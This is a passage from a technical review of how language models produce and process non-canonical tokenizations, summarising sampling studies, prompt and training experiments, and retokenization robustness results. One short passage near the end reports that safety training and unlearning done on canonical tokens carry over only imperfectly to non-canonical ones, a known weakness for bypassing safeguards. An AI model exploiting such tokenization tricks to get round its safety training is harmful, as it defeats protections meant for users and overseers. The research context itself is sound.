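The curve would also level off if some kinds of output were much more error-prone than others. Suppose 60% of outputs have a 1 in 50 chance of an error at each step, and the other 40% never have one. After 256 tokens, almost all of the error-prone outputs have become non-canonical. The share of canonical outputs then stays at about 40% however long the rest continue, even though the chance of an error at each step hasn't fallen for any output. The published curves don't show how many outputs were still running at each length, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

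### Which pairs of tokens go wrong

In an appendix, Vieira and colleagues list each model's 20 most frequent non-canonical pairs, measured by average occurrences per output across 2,000 outputs. Because most non-canonical pairs are too rare to count reliably, the researchers describe an estimator that adds up, at each step, the probabilities of all tokens that would complete such a pair, whether or not those tokens were sampled.

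The pairs fall into a few broad types (this grouping isn't from the paper).

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unusual spaces | two no-break spaces, two tabs, two full-width spaces of the kind used in Chinese and Japanese |
| Punctuation and symbols | ,\|, and )\|— and +\|y and (((\|sqrt |
| Word and ending | normal\|ized, polite\|ly, eat\|en, wrong\|ful |
| Other word parts | ce\|iling, coll\|ide, diff\|usion |
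| Names | An\|nie, G\|hana, Rivers\|ide |
| Capitals | US\|A, ESP\|N, UP\|LOAD |

Unusual spaces make up 57% to 72% of the total frequency in the Llama lists. The most frequent pair for Llama 3.1 8B is two full-width spaces, at about ten per 1,000 outputs. Unusual spaces account for about a quarter of the total in the lists for GPT-2 medium and large, and don't appear in the list for GPT-2 small. Some of these pairs may be false alarms, because the encoder may keep two no-break spaces apart before a word for the same reason it keeps two line breaks apart. Pairs of line breaks don't appear in the lists, perhaps because they were among the pairs that Vieira and colleagues had decided to allow.

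Many of the other pairs split a common word. After "normal", the text "ized" is a good continuation, but the encoder uses a single token for "normalized". Some splits follow the structure of the word, as in polite|ly, while others, such as ce|iling, don't. Vieira and colleagues found no clear pattern in which words the models get wrong.

The lists also differ widely between models. A few pairs of spaces and the double comma appear for more than one model, but no pair of word parts does. The top entry for GPT-2 small is ri|eros, which occurs about four times per 1,000 outputs. In a sample of 2,000 outputs, a single text that repeats a name eight times would be enough to produce that rate, so a different sample of the same size could give quite different lists.

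The most frequent non-canonical pairs account for only a small share of all occurrences. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 20 listed pairs together occur about 0.018 times per output. If 62% of outputs are non-canonical, all non-canonical pairs together must occur at least 0.62 times per output, so the list covers at most 3% of them. No unlisted pair can be more frequent than the last one on the list. If both sets of figures are right, the remaining errors must involve more than 6,000 other pairs, and correcting a few pairs would hardly change Z.

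### Most words are canonical, but many outputs aren't

A low canonicality rate may seem hard to reconcile with the scoring studies, in which most words had a canonical share close to 100%. But the canonicality rate and the canonical share are closely related:

$$Z = \sum_{\sigma} p(\tau(\sigma)) = \sum_{\sigma} p(\sigma)\,\frac{p(\tau(\sigma))}{p(\sigma)}$$

The fraction on the right is the canonical share of the text σ, so Z is the average canonical share of the texts the model generates.

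Even when non-canonical words are rare, a long text is likely to contain at least one. If each word had a 99.8% chance of being tokenized canonically, independently of the others, a 500-word text would have a 37% chance of being entirely canonical, which is about the rate for Llama 3.1 8B.

The chance of sampling a non-canonical token also depends on the kind of text. Forbidding these tokens at each step improves the log-loss of Llama 3.1 8B by less than 0.1 bits on Penn Treebank sentences, which average 22 words. This means the model has less than a 7% chance of drawing a forbidden token somewhere along a typical sentence. On WikiText, which has unusual markup, the improvement is 2.4 bits, which corresponds to a chance of about 80%. WikiText passages are only about two and a half times as long, so length can't explain most of the difference.

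GPT-2's own writing seems to be more canonical than human text of the same length. The smallest GPT-2 has a canonical share of 27% on its own outputs, while the figures from Chirkova and colleagues imply 14% for 1,000 characters of news, even though many of the GPT-2 outputs are much longer. Human writers use names and technical terms that the model would rarely choose, and these words have low canonical shares. The two figures are also averaged differently. Z, the figure for GPT-2, averages the shares directly, while the human figure comes from an average of logarithms, which a few texts with very low shares can lower a lot.

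### Do larger models make fewer errors?

In the discussion below *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a commenter reports that between 0% and 5% of tokens were non-canonical, depending on the context, and close to 0% for English prompts. The percentage fell as models got larger, a trend that was strong within a family of models and weaker across families. A co-author of the post replies that they saw no such fall, with or without a prompt, and points to Qwen3-30B. Both claims are informal. The commenter calls the results messy and hasn't written them up properly, and a single large model is weak evidence about the effect of size.

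The commenter suggests that the two sides are measuring different things, since one counts tokens and the other counts complete outputs. For example, if a small model makes an error at 0.4% of steps and writes 250 tokens, while a large one makes an error at 0.2% of steps and writes 500, the large model has half the error rate per token, but about 37% of outputs are canonical for both. If the outputs were much longer, nearly all would be non-canonical for either model, and a count of outputs would show little difference.

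Errors that occur in clusters raise the count per token more than the count per output. A model that repeats the same wrongly split name 50 times in one output produces many bad tokens but only one bad output. The count per token also depends on what researchers count as an error, since normal|ized could be one error or two.

The rates from Vieira and colleagues are per output, and they don't rise or fall steadily with model size either. GPT-2 large does better than the two smaller GPT-2 models, which supports the commenter. But among the Llama models, the 3-billion-parameter model does best, and the 8-billion model is hardly better than the 1-billion model. Without the output lengths, we can't tell from these rates whether the larger models make fewer errors per token. Qwen3-30B is also hard to classify by size, because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one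 token.

The two sides largely agree on a possible cause. The commenter suspects that models write non-canonical tokens mostly where they are worse at predicting text, and that larger and better-trained models do this less often. The author accepts that small models may lack the capacity to learn the canonical tokenization well, especially in languages other than English. If so, the error rate per token should fall during training as well as with model size. Researchers could check this by testing saved versions of the same model on outputs of a fixed length.

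## What prompt and training experiments show about the causes

Experiments that change the prompt or the training data show what raises or lowers the rate of non-canonical outputs. They provide more evidence about the causes than counts do, since counts only measure how often models write such outputs.

### Asking a model to join two words

The commenter who measured errors per token also looked for prompts that would produce non-canonical output. Several failed, but one that worked asks the model to write two words in order with no space or other separator, and to output only the result. When asked to join "key" and "board", Llama-3.2-1B wrote the two tokens key|board, although its tokenizer has a single token for "keyboard". The commenter kept only the outputs that spelled the target word.

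| Target words | Outputs that spelled each word | Non-canonical |
|---|---|---|
| keyboard | 8 | all |
| overflow, lighthouse | 6 | all |
| everyone, upload | 4 | all |
| outside, background | 3 | all |
| something | 1 | all |
| download | 3 | 2 |
| inside | 3 | 1 |

In total, 38 of the 41 outputs were non-canonical. The same commenter found almost no non-canonical tokens with ordinary English prompts, so this prompt clearly had a large effect, even though the test was small.

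The test can't show that some words are more prone to non-canonical tokenization than others. "Keyboard" and "inside" have 11 outputs between them, of which two are canonical, both for "inside". If the two words had the same underlying rate, both canonical outputs would be for "inside" about 5% of the time. But "inside" has the lowest non-canonical rate of ten words, so a gap of this size could easily be chance.

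A bigger problem is that the prompt contains both parts as separate words. A model that copies "key" and then "board" will write key|board, even if it would write "keyboard" as a single token elsewhere. A useful control would be to describe a keyboard without naming its parts and see which tokens the model uses in its answer.

The commenter thinks models put words together from parts by default, and that training on canonical text suppresses this. A model asked for "key" writes the token "key", so the obvious way to write "key" and "board" in a row is to write both tokens. A co-author of the post suspects instead that models fail to correct errors. On this view, the model has learned the canonical tokens, but less well in some contexts, where it spreads its probability over too many tokens. It sometimes draws a wrong one and then carries on with the word.

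If building words from parts is a general habit, some fixed text at the start of a prompt might trigger it in any task. The co-author doubts such a text exists, but neither side reports testing this.

GPT-2's tokenizer splits numbers irregularly, and the commenter says GPT-2 sometimes writes them with non-canonical tokens. The commenter hasn't seen this in modern models, whose tokenizers split numbers by simple rules. These observations don't settle the question either, because a simple rule would both leave fewer errors to correct and make it easier for training to suppress a habit. And if a vocabulary has only single-digit tokens, each number can be tokenized in only one way.

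### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

A prompt can also make the canonical sequence unavailable. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) show this in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* by giving GPT-2 the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". GPT-2 gives the next token "␣one", where ␣ stands for a space, a probability of 98% and then completes the proverb.

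If the user leaves a space at the end of the prompt, the encoder turns it into a separate token. GPT-2 would then have to continue with "one" rather than "␣one", which would put two spaces in the text. But ␣|one is non-canonical, and the probability of "one" is only about 1 in 2 million. The most likely continuation is now "ills of the world are seen", possibly because GPT-2's encoder leaves the space separate before "ills", so the pair appeared in training.

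In *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024) use a simpler example to show that even a perfect model would have this problem. The texts are random strings of the letters A and B, where an A has, say, a 70% chance of being followed by another A. The vocabulary has the tokens A, B and AA, and the encoder joins As in pairs from the left, so AAAB becomes AA|A|B.

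A single A token therefore appears only at the end of a run of As, and the next letter is always B. If a user types the prompt "A", the next letter should be another A 70% of the time, but a model that has learned the encoded text perfectly will always write B.

So the bad continuations occur because the model has learned the canonical sequences well. A model that continues such a prompt with the right text is going against the patterns in its training data.

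### Token healing

A common repair, called token healing, works on the end of the prompt:

1. Encode the prompt.
2. Remove its last token.
3. Generate a new token, allowing only those that start with the removed text.
4. Continue as usual.

In the proverb, step 2 removes the separate space. The most likely token that starts with a space is "␣one", so GPT-2 completes the proverb again.

Token healing fails when fixing the prompt requires removing more than its last token. For the prompt "Hello, worl", the encoder produces Hello|,|␣wor|l, and GPT-2's most likely next token turns this into "Hello, worlwide". Token healing removes the "l" but leaves "␣wor", which still rules out the canonical token "␣world". The most likely token that starts with "l" is "l" itself, so the procedure restores the original token sequence.

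*Empowering Character-level Text Infilling by Eliminating Sub-Tokens* (2024) describes another failure, in which the last token of the prompt is "delim". No other token starts with these letters, so token healing changes nothing, even though "delim" could combine with the token before it.

The exact solution is to consider every token sequence whose text starts with the prompt, including those whose last token extends past the prompt. Vieira and colleagues (2024) count 36,608 such sequences for "Hello, worl", of which Hello|,|␣world has 98.2% of the total probability. Their method samples one of these sequences in proportion to its probability and lets the model continue from there. Because the number of sequences can grow exponentially with prompt length, Vieira and colleagues keep only the most likely ones in practice.

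### How strongly models avoid non-canonical continuations

In English, users can usually avoid the problem by ending prompts with a complete word and no space. That isn't enough in Chinese. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are you going to finish that?* that 14% to 25% of Chinese word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. For six of the seven tokenizers they checked, more than half of punctuation marks in code end inside a longer token.

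They measured the effect by asking models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code. The prompt contained the full text and the start of the repetition, cut off at a natural boundary that fell in the middle of a token. For comparison, they shortened the repetition to the previous token boundary. They also tested token healing and ByteSampler, an exact method from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how often Qwen3-32B continued correctly.

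| End of prompt | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a token boundary | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Inside a token | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Inside a token, with token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Inside a token, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All the other models had the same difficulty, with between 4% and 27% correct when the prompt ended inside a token.

The canonical sequence for the full text has a token that crosses the end of the prompt, so a correct continuation will nearly always be non-canonical. The second row therefore shows roughly how often Qwen3-32B writes a non-canonical sequence when the correct text requires one. Usually it writes different text instead, even though the correct text is in the prompt.

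This is hard to reconcile with a strong general habit of building words from parts. Xu and colleagues also give an English example. When a prompt ends with "natural language processin", Llama-3.2-1B, the model from the word-joining test, gives "g" a probability of only 0.2%. Its encoder always uses a single token for "␣processing", so the tokens ␣process|in indicate that some other word is coming.

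Copying could explain both results. In the word-joining test, the prompt contains "key" and "board" as separate tokens, which the model can reuse. In the repetition task, the full text contains the uncut token, so the model has no split version to copy.

Larger models did no better on the repetition task, and some did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the tokenizer more closely and so give "g" a lower probability of coming next. This supports the view that larger models make fewer non-canonical errors, but the test forces a bad token boundary on the model and doesn't measure how often it makes these errors when writing freely.

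Prompts that end inside a token can't explain the canonicality rates in the sampling studies. They affect only the boundary between prompt and output, and the lowest rates come from models that had no prompt text to continue.

### Training text that developers encode in pieces

All of this assumes that the training data contains only canonical sequences. It may not if developers encode parts of a text separately and then join the tokens. For example, "␣process" and "ing" are each canonical, but the joined sequence ␣process|ing is not.

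Software often encodes each chat turn separately, which should not create non-canonical sequences where the turns meet. Xu and colleagues point out that special tokens separate the prompt from the response in chat applications. The last token of one turn is never next to the first token of the next, so BPE has nothing to merge. A format that joined questions directly to answers could produce non-canonical pairs, but only at the joins.

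Many code models also train on "fill-in-the-middle" data, which teaches them to complete code at the user's cursor. Developers cut a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, and put the middle last. The cuts can fall inside a word. In the most common format, a special token stands before the middle, so the two halves of a cut word are never adjacent. In another format, the middle directly follows the beginning, so if developers encode the two parts separately, the training data will contain non-canonical token pairs.

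Phan and colleagues tested the second format with CodeLlama-7b, a code model from Meta. Their exact method, which corrects for prompts that end inside a token, improved the results by 18%. The improvement should have been smaller if CodeLlama's training data had often included words split this way.

Cutting long documents to fit a model's maximum input length rarely makes their token sequences non-canonical. With pure BPE, whether a sequence is canonical depends only on its pairs of neighbouring tokens, so any unbroken piece of a canonical sequence is canonical too. Pre-tokenization allows rare exceptions, for instance when a cut comes right after two line breaks.

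### Training with random tokenization

Some developers vary the tokenization on purpose. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) introduced BPE-dropout, a version of BPE that randomly skips merges while encoding the training text. At each step, the encoder ignores each possible merge with a fixed probability, usually 10%, and applies the highest-ranked merge that is left. It stops when none is left.

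With the toy merge list, the encoder might reach t|a|b|le, where "a" can join either "b" or "t". Normally it joins "a" and "b" because that merge ranks higher. If it skips that merge but makes the other, which happens 9% of the time, it produces ta|b|le. If it skips both, which happens 1% of the time, it stops at t|a|b|le. The training data then contains the pair t|a, which ordinary BPE never produces.

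Provilkov and colleagues trained translation systems this way and tested them on input tokenized with standard BPE. Scores improved in all 12 combinations of languages and directions, by up to 2.3 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations.

The systems' translations had about the same number of tokens as those of ordinary systems, although the training sentences had about 1.25 times as many tokens as with standard BPE. Provilkov and colleagues attribute this to beam search, which keeps several likely partial translations and returns the best complete one. Beam search favours frequent tokens, whereas random samples would follow the training data more closely.

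Even a model that has learned many non-canonical sequences may therefore rarely write them if the software always searches for the most likely output. Length is only a rough check, because a few extra splits would hardly change the average, and a non-canonical sequence can have the same number of tokens as the canonical one, as Th|ing and T|hing do.

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method for language models. It encodes the text normally, then picks a token at random and splits it into two tokens from the vocabulary if possible. It does this once for every ten tokens, so a 200-token text gets up to 20 splits. A single split is enough to make the text non-canonical.

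StochasTok keeps every border between the original tokens, so it can turn t|able into t|ab|le but not into ta|b|le. BPE-dropout can produce both.

Sims and colleagues used their pretraining method on a model with 50 million parameters, training it on web text, and then fine-tuned it on questions about spelling, such as which of four words has the most n's. It learned to answer almost perfectly, while the same model with ordinary pretraining did not. The method didn't lower the model's scores on standard language benchmarks. It also worked when they used it only for 2,000 further training steps after 30,000 ordinary ones.

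The StochasTok tests measure the models' spelling ability and how they respond to differently split prompts, not how often they produce non-canonical sequences. But if random samples are tokenized like the training data, as Provilkov and colleagues expect, almost every long sample from a StochasTok model should be non-canonical, at least before any fine-tuning on canonical text.

The commenter showed with a tiny model that this kind of training can carry over to the output. The model learned addition from sums that used tokens of one, two and three digits, and it writes 5|2|1 where the canonical sequence is the single token 521. It could do the sums one digit at a time but was too small to do them with three-digit tokens. A model might therefore benefit from non-canonical output, but the commenter trained this one to produce it and knows of no existing model that learned to do so by itself.

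Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FragToken*, show that people who control a model's training can deliberately raise its rate of non-canonical output.

### Which models these exceptions could affect

Training with random tokenization could explain a model's non-canonical output. Xu and colleagues mention one large example, DeepSeek-V3, whose developers randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks. This could lead the model to write split punctuation, but it wouldn't explain splits inside ordinary words.

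Training with BPE-dropout is a less likely explanation for most large models, because its benefits shrink as the amount of data grows. With 16 million sentence pairs, using BPE-dropout for both languages lowered the BLEU score from 34.4 to 33.7. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) reports that BPE-dropout helps language models most when data is scarce, and cites an earlier study that found no significant gain with about 1.7 billion tokens. Random splitting also makes the training text longer, so processing it takes more compute.

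Chat training and reinforcement learning on a model's own samples come after pretraining, so they can't explain non-canonical output in base models. Fill-in-the-middle training can happen earlier, but it mainly concerns code. None of these is a good explanation for why GPT-2 writes ri|eros.

Phan and colleagues showed that a model gives non-canonical sequences some probability, as softmax requires, even when its training data contains none. They trained a small transformer on random strings that they had generated and encoded themselves, so they could be sure that every training sequence was canonical.

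They describe this probability as very low compared with that of canonical sequences. This is consistent with the sampling studies, since even rare errors add up over a long output. But random strings with a tiny vocabulary are much easier to learn than natural language, so the experiment can't show whether imperfect learning from purely canonical text leads to errors as often as in real models.

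The models that Sims and colleagues trained could be used to test this. The team trained an ordinary model and a StochasTok model on the same web text, but the ordinary model was trained only on standard encodings. Sampling from both and running the round-trip test would show how often a language model writes non-canonical sequences with and without such examples in its training data.

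## What models understand of retokenized input

Researchers can also split a familiar kind of text into unusual tokens and check whether a model's answers get worse. The text stays the same, so any change in the answers comes from the tokenization. These experiments test how models handle non-canonical sequences as input, not how often models write them. The results are still relevant to why models write them, because a model that treats key|board and "keyboard" as the same word might have some reason to give both probability.

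### How to draw a random tokenization

In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues retokenized prompts in two ways. Character-level tokenization uses one token per character. Random tokenization splits each canonical token into smaller ones, with every possible split equally likely.

To make every tokenization equally likely, the software weights its choice of each piece by the number of ways to finish the word after it. In the toy vocabulary, "able" has five tokenizations, and the first piece can be "able", "ab" or "a". Choosing "able" finishes the word, which counts as one way, while "ab" and "a" each leave two ways to finish it. The software therefore picks "able" with probability 1/5 and "ab" and "a" with probability 2/5 each. If it chose among the three with equal probability, it would leave the word whole a third of the time instead of a fifth.

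Like StochasTok, this method keeps every border between canonical tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) applies the same weighting to the whole text, so all seven tokenizations of "table" are equally likely, including ta|b|le.

Both methods mostly produce sequences of many small tokens. They change the tokenization far more than a model's own errors do, since those usually affect only a small percentage of tokens.

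### How much accuracy models keep

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. The table shows what share of its original score each model kept on average.

| Model | Random tokenization | Character-level tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages overstate how well the weaker models handle retokenized input, because 11 of the benchmarks are multiple choice and a model can score points by guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 32.4% with character-level input. It kept 42% of its score, but guessing among four options would give an accuracy of 25%, so it kept only 14% of its advantage over guessing. The correction makes almost no difference for Qwen, which fell from 86.4% to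 83.8%.

The models kept more of their performance when they wrote out an answer than when they only picked an option. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing a longer answer soon has some of its own canonical tokens to work from. Ghosh and Jyothi report the opposite pattern, so the difference may depend on the tasks.

Larger models lose less accuracy when their input is retokenized. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that character-level input lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on the easier half of the ARC questions by 24.5 percentage points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion. Larger models are better at the tasks, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Ghosh and Jyothi found that Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters were about equally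 accurate on a set of multilingual maths problems with canonical input, but the relative loss from random tokenization fell from 21% to 16% as model size increased.

### Distance from the canonical sequence

Zheng and colleagues measured how far a tokenization is from the canonical one by dividing its token count by the canonical count. The canonical t|able has two tokens, so this length ratio is 1.5 for t|ab|le and 2.5 for t|a|b|l|e. They varied the ratio by running BPE-dropout with 10% to 90% of merges skipped. On average, performance fell as the ratio rose.

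The length ratio is easy to compute, but it misses changes that don't affect the number of tokens, such as Th|ing for T|hing.

Other researchers find the same trend with different measures. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as a normalised count of splits rises, though random tokenization during training reduces the drop. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) samples 128 tokenizations at each distance from the canonical one and always scores the answers in their canonical form. Accuracy fell smoothly with distance, so tokenizations close to the canonical one did little harm.

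### Tasks where retokenization helps

A non-canonical sequence is sometimes a better input than the canonical one. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks for which they expected another tokenization to work better, and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them.

| Task | Tokenization of the input | Canonical accuracy | Accuracy after retokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | Characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
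| Find words for an acronym | Characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the description of some code | Characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The arithmetic task changed only the borders between tokens. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so it splits 8492079913 into 849|207|991|3. Grouping from the right gives 8|492|079|913, which has the same number of tokens but puts the borders where people write commas in large numbers. The last group then holds the hundreds, tens and units, whatever the length of the number.

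Character tokens don't help with every spelling task. One of the 20 benchmarks, CUTE, has questions about changing words and letters in a text, and Llama's score on it fell from 68.0% to 52.7% with character-level input.

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) tried retokenization as a way to get varied answers from a model. They gave OLMo-2 many tokenizations of the same programming problem and always took the most likely next token, so that all the variety came from the input. This solved a few problems that ordinary random sampling from the canonical prompt didn't, but ordinary sampling solved more overall for the same number of prompt tokens. Adding typos to the prompt also worked better than retokenizing it, even though typos change the text.

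### Understanding a prompt and continuing it

Base models, which have only been through pretraining, do much worse with retokenized prompts. Zheng and colleagues gave character-level prompts to the base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama, and at most 32% of the words in the replies were on a list of 10,000 common English words. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses.

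To find out which part of fine-tuning mattered, they trained Llama-3.2-1B several times, changing one thing each time. After normal fine-tuning, 79% of the words in its replies were on the list. The model stayed robust when they replaced the chat format with the plain labels "Question" and "Answer". The share fell to 7% when they joined instruction and response with nothing in between, and to 18% when they kept the chat format but replaced the instruction with the first part of the response. The model apparently needs to learn that the prompt and the reply are separate texts by different writers.

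Zheng and colleagues propose that both kinds of model recognise the words but treat them as misspelled. A base model continues text in the same style, so it adds misspellings of its own, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however badly the user writes.

They ran two tests with Llama-3.1-8B. In the first, they asked the model to repeat a word written in character tokens and correct any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. In the second, they asked which of two words had a spelling mistake, where one was a real misspelling in canonical tokens and the other a correct word in character tokens. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The instruction-tuned model did only slightly better, at 55.8%, but if they used each of their 500 words once, guessing would produce a score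 that high only about 1% of the time, so this model may have some ability to tell the two apart.

So a base model may be able to process a retokenized prompt even when it replies poorly. Jain and colleagues also found signs of this ability before fine-tuning. They took saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in pretraining and compared their hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. As pretraining went on, the hidden state at the end of a retokenized prompt moved closer to the one for the canonical prompt in every layer they plotted except the last.

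The same happened with typos, so this doesn't show that the model learned anything specific about tokenization. Some of the opposite trend in the last layer may reflect the overall size of the hidden states rather than how similar they are, because that layer only rescales the output of the one before.

### Differences between languages

Most of these results are for English. Zheng and colleagues ran a small check in Chinese, where character-level input lowered Qwen's scores on two benchmarks by only two to four points. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages on six tasks, including school science questions, maths problems and reading comprehension. They retokenized the whole prompt, including the answer options, and averaged the results over five random draws. The table shows how much of its canonical score each model lost.

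| Model | Random tokenization | Character-level tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama lost about twice as much as in the English tests by Zheng and colleagues, where it lost 12.3% and 20.6%. The tasks also differ, so language may not explain the whole gap. But English was among the most stable languages within the multilingual study as well. As the tokens got smaller, Qwen3's accuracy barely changed in English but fell more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian.

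Ghosh and Jyothi link these differences to fragmentation, the average number of tokens the tokenizer uses per word, and conclude that languages with more fragmented words are more sensitive to retokenization. Their main statistical evidence is a regression that predicts whether a model answers a retokenized question correctly, based on its answer to the canonical version and the fragmentation of that question. For English, one more token per word is associated with a fall of about two thirds in the odds of a correct answer. The effect is almost as large for Chinese but much smaller for Italian and Basque, where the odds fall by about 13%.

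These regressions compare questions within a language, so they can't show why one language does worse than another. They also cover only four languages. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they haven't separated fragmentation from other possible causes, such as the amount of training text in each language.

The link also can't hold at the upper end. If a tokenizer already splits a language into single characters, each text has only one tokenization, so retokenizing it changes nothing. Qwen3's tokenizer comes close to this for nine languages, mostly from South Asia, so Ghosh and Jyothi left them out of the main comparison. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 tokenizations with Qwen3's tokenizer and about 10^60 with Gemma's. On science questions in Gujarati, random tokenization lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 1.7 points and Gemma's by 4.2.

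Another test used the hidden state at the end of a sentence to find its translation among sentences in another language. High-resource European languages lost the most accuracy, though their accuracy was also the highest to begin with. Which languages are affected most therefore depends on the task.

Longer input could by itself make a prompt harder to process, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions using only tokenizations within 5% of the canonical length. They write that the loss largely persists. With sequences up to 5% longer, accuracy fell by 7.8 points in Hungarian and 5.3 in Arabic, but by only 0.1 in English, and rose slightly in French. Averaged over the 24 languages they list, the relative loss was about 3.6%, compared with at least 8.5% for every model under unrestricted random tokenization on these questions.

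This comparison doesn't isolate length, because a sequence of nearly canonical length usually has fewer changed tokens too. It is still the most relevant of these tests to models' own output, because errors there also leave most tokens unchanged. In English, a few such changes seem to do almost no harm.

### How models rebuild split words

Models could process the pieces of a split word directly or first recombine them into the whole word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) proposes that models develop an implicit vocabulary during pretraining that includes multi-token words and names, such as "northeastern". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that hidden states in the early to middle layers come to represent the whole word, including when researchers have artificially split a single-token word. For 23% of multi-token words, however, the researchers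 never found the whole word in the hidden states of its last token.

Finding a word in a model's hidden states doesn't show that the model uses it, so Yang and colleagues combined measurements of this kind with interventions. They gave three instruction-tuned models character-level questions and compared each hidden state with the model's vocabulary. They counted a canonical token as recovered if it was among the five best matches for any character in the prompt. At the best layer, Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the canonical tokens, Llama-3.2-3B between 56% and 71%, and Qwen2.5-7B between 51% and 55%.

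Yang and colleagues then removed the part of the hidden states that matched each canonical token. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers, but hardly at all when they started in the late ones. They report no comparison with removing an unrelated part of the same size, so general damage to the hidden states could explain some of the drop.

Attention lets a model use information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. In their second intervention, they blocked attention between characters of the same canonical token and left the rest alone. Doing this in the early layers lowered both accuracy and the number of recovered tokens. In one example, they asked for the capital of France and blocked attention only among the letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%. Most of the other likely answers were other cities, such as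 Rome and Berlin, so the model was still responding to the question about a capital but had largely lost the information about which country it concerned.

These interventions are evidence of causation, not just correlation. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show which of the parallel attention heads in a layer are responsible. Recovery can't fully explain robustness, because Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen on the easier science questions but lost 35.8 points of accuracy, while Qwen lost 2.3.

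In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) identified individual attention heads that help rebuild split words in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They compared pairs of artificially split words with the same second token, such as po|or and err|or. The model rebuilds "poor" well, meaning that its hidden state ends up close to the one for the single token "poor", but it rebuilds "error" badly. They copied one early layer's attention output from the first word to the second and let the model continue. Over about 6,400 such pairs, this moved the second word's final hidden state 53% of the way towards the first word's. Copying the output of just three heads moved it 39% of the way.

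For pairs with the same first token, such as fo|lder and fo|od, copying the attention output had almost no effect. Copying the output of the feed-forward network, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, closed 53% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention carries information about the first token forward and the feed-forward network combines it with the last token. They found the same two stages in twelve models but name specific attention heads only for Llama 2.

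Whether a model recognizes a split word can depend on where the word is split. After ad|vanced, the model's predictions are almost the same as after the single token "advanced". The split advance|d follows the structure of the word, but the predictions after it include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

*Adversarial Tokenization* and *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) report that safety training, knowledge editing and unlearning done on canonical sequences carry over only imperfectly to non-canonical ones. This happens because different tokenizations of the same text don't lead to exactly the same computation.

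### From reading to writing

A model can process a non-canonical sequence correctly and still almost never write it. The reading tests depend on the probability of an answer y after a given sequence, p(y | δ), while the canonicality rate depends on the probability of the sequence itself, p(δ). For example, a model might give exactly the same answers after t|able and ta|b|le, even if the probability that it writes ta|b|le is one in a billion.

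With pure BPE, everything before a model's first error is canonical, as long as the prompt is canonical and doesn't end inside a token. The model's ability to process non-canonical input can matter only after that error, when the output has already failed the round-trip test, so it can't directly affect the canonicality rate.

The ability to read split words could still indirectly lead a model to write them. A model that has learned that "normal" and "ized" together make "normalized" might use the same knowledge when it chooses a token after "normal", and so give "ized" a higher score. This is close to the LessWrong commenter's view that models build words from parts by default. If the effect were strong, models that are better at reading split words should also write more of them. Larger models are much better at reading them, but the sampling studies show no matching rise in non-canonical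 output, and the commenter's own counts fell with size. This is weak evidence against a strong effect, since the reading and sampling studies mostly used different models.

Zheng and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models write canonical tokens even when the prompt is tokenized randomly or character by character, and describe models as "very unlikely" to generate non-canonical ones. They don't give a rate, and even if such errors are rare, they can accumulate over a long output. Still, a model that reused the tokens in its prompt would have answered a character-level question one character at a time, so their observation limits how far copying from the prompt can explain results like key|board.

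A model's ability to process non-canonical input may matter more after its first error, because its own output then becomes part of that input. Base models tend to continue a character-level prompt with more misspellings, and the model Cao and Rimell tested strongly favoured the earlier tokenization when a word came up again. A model that splits a name wrongly once could therefore keep splitting it the same way for the rest of the text, which would produce clusters of errors.

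## What happens in deployed systems

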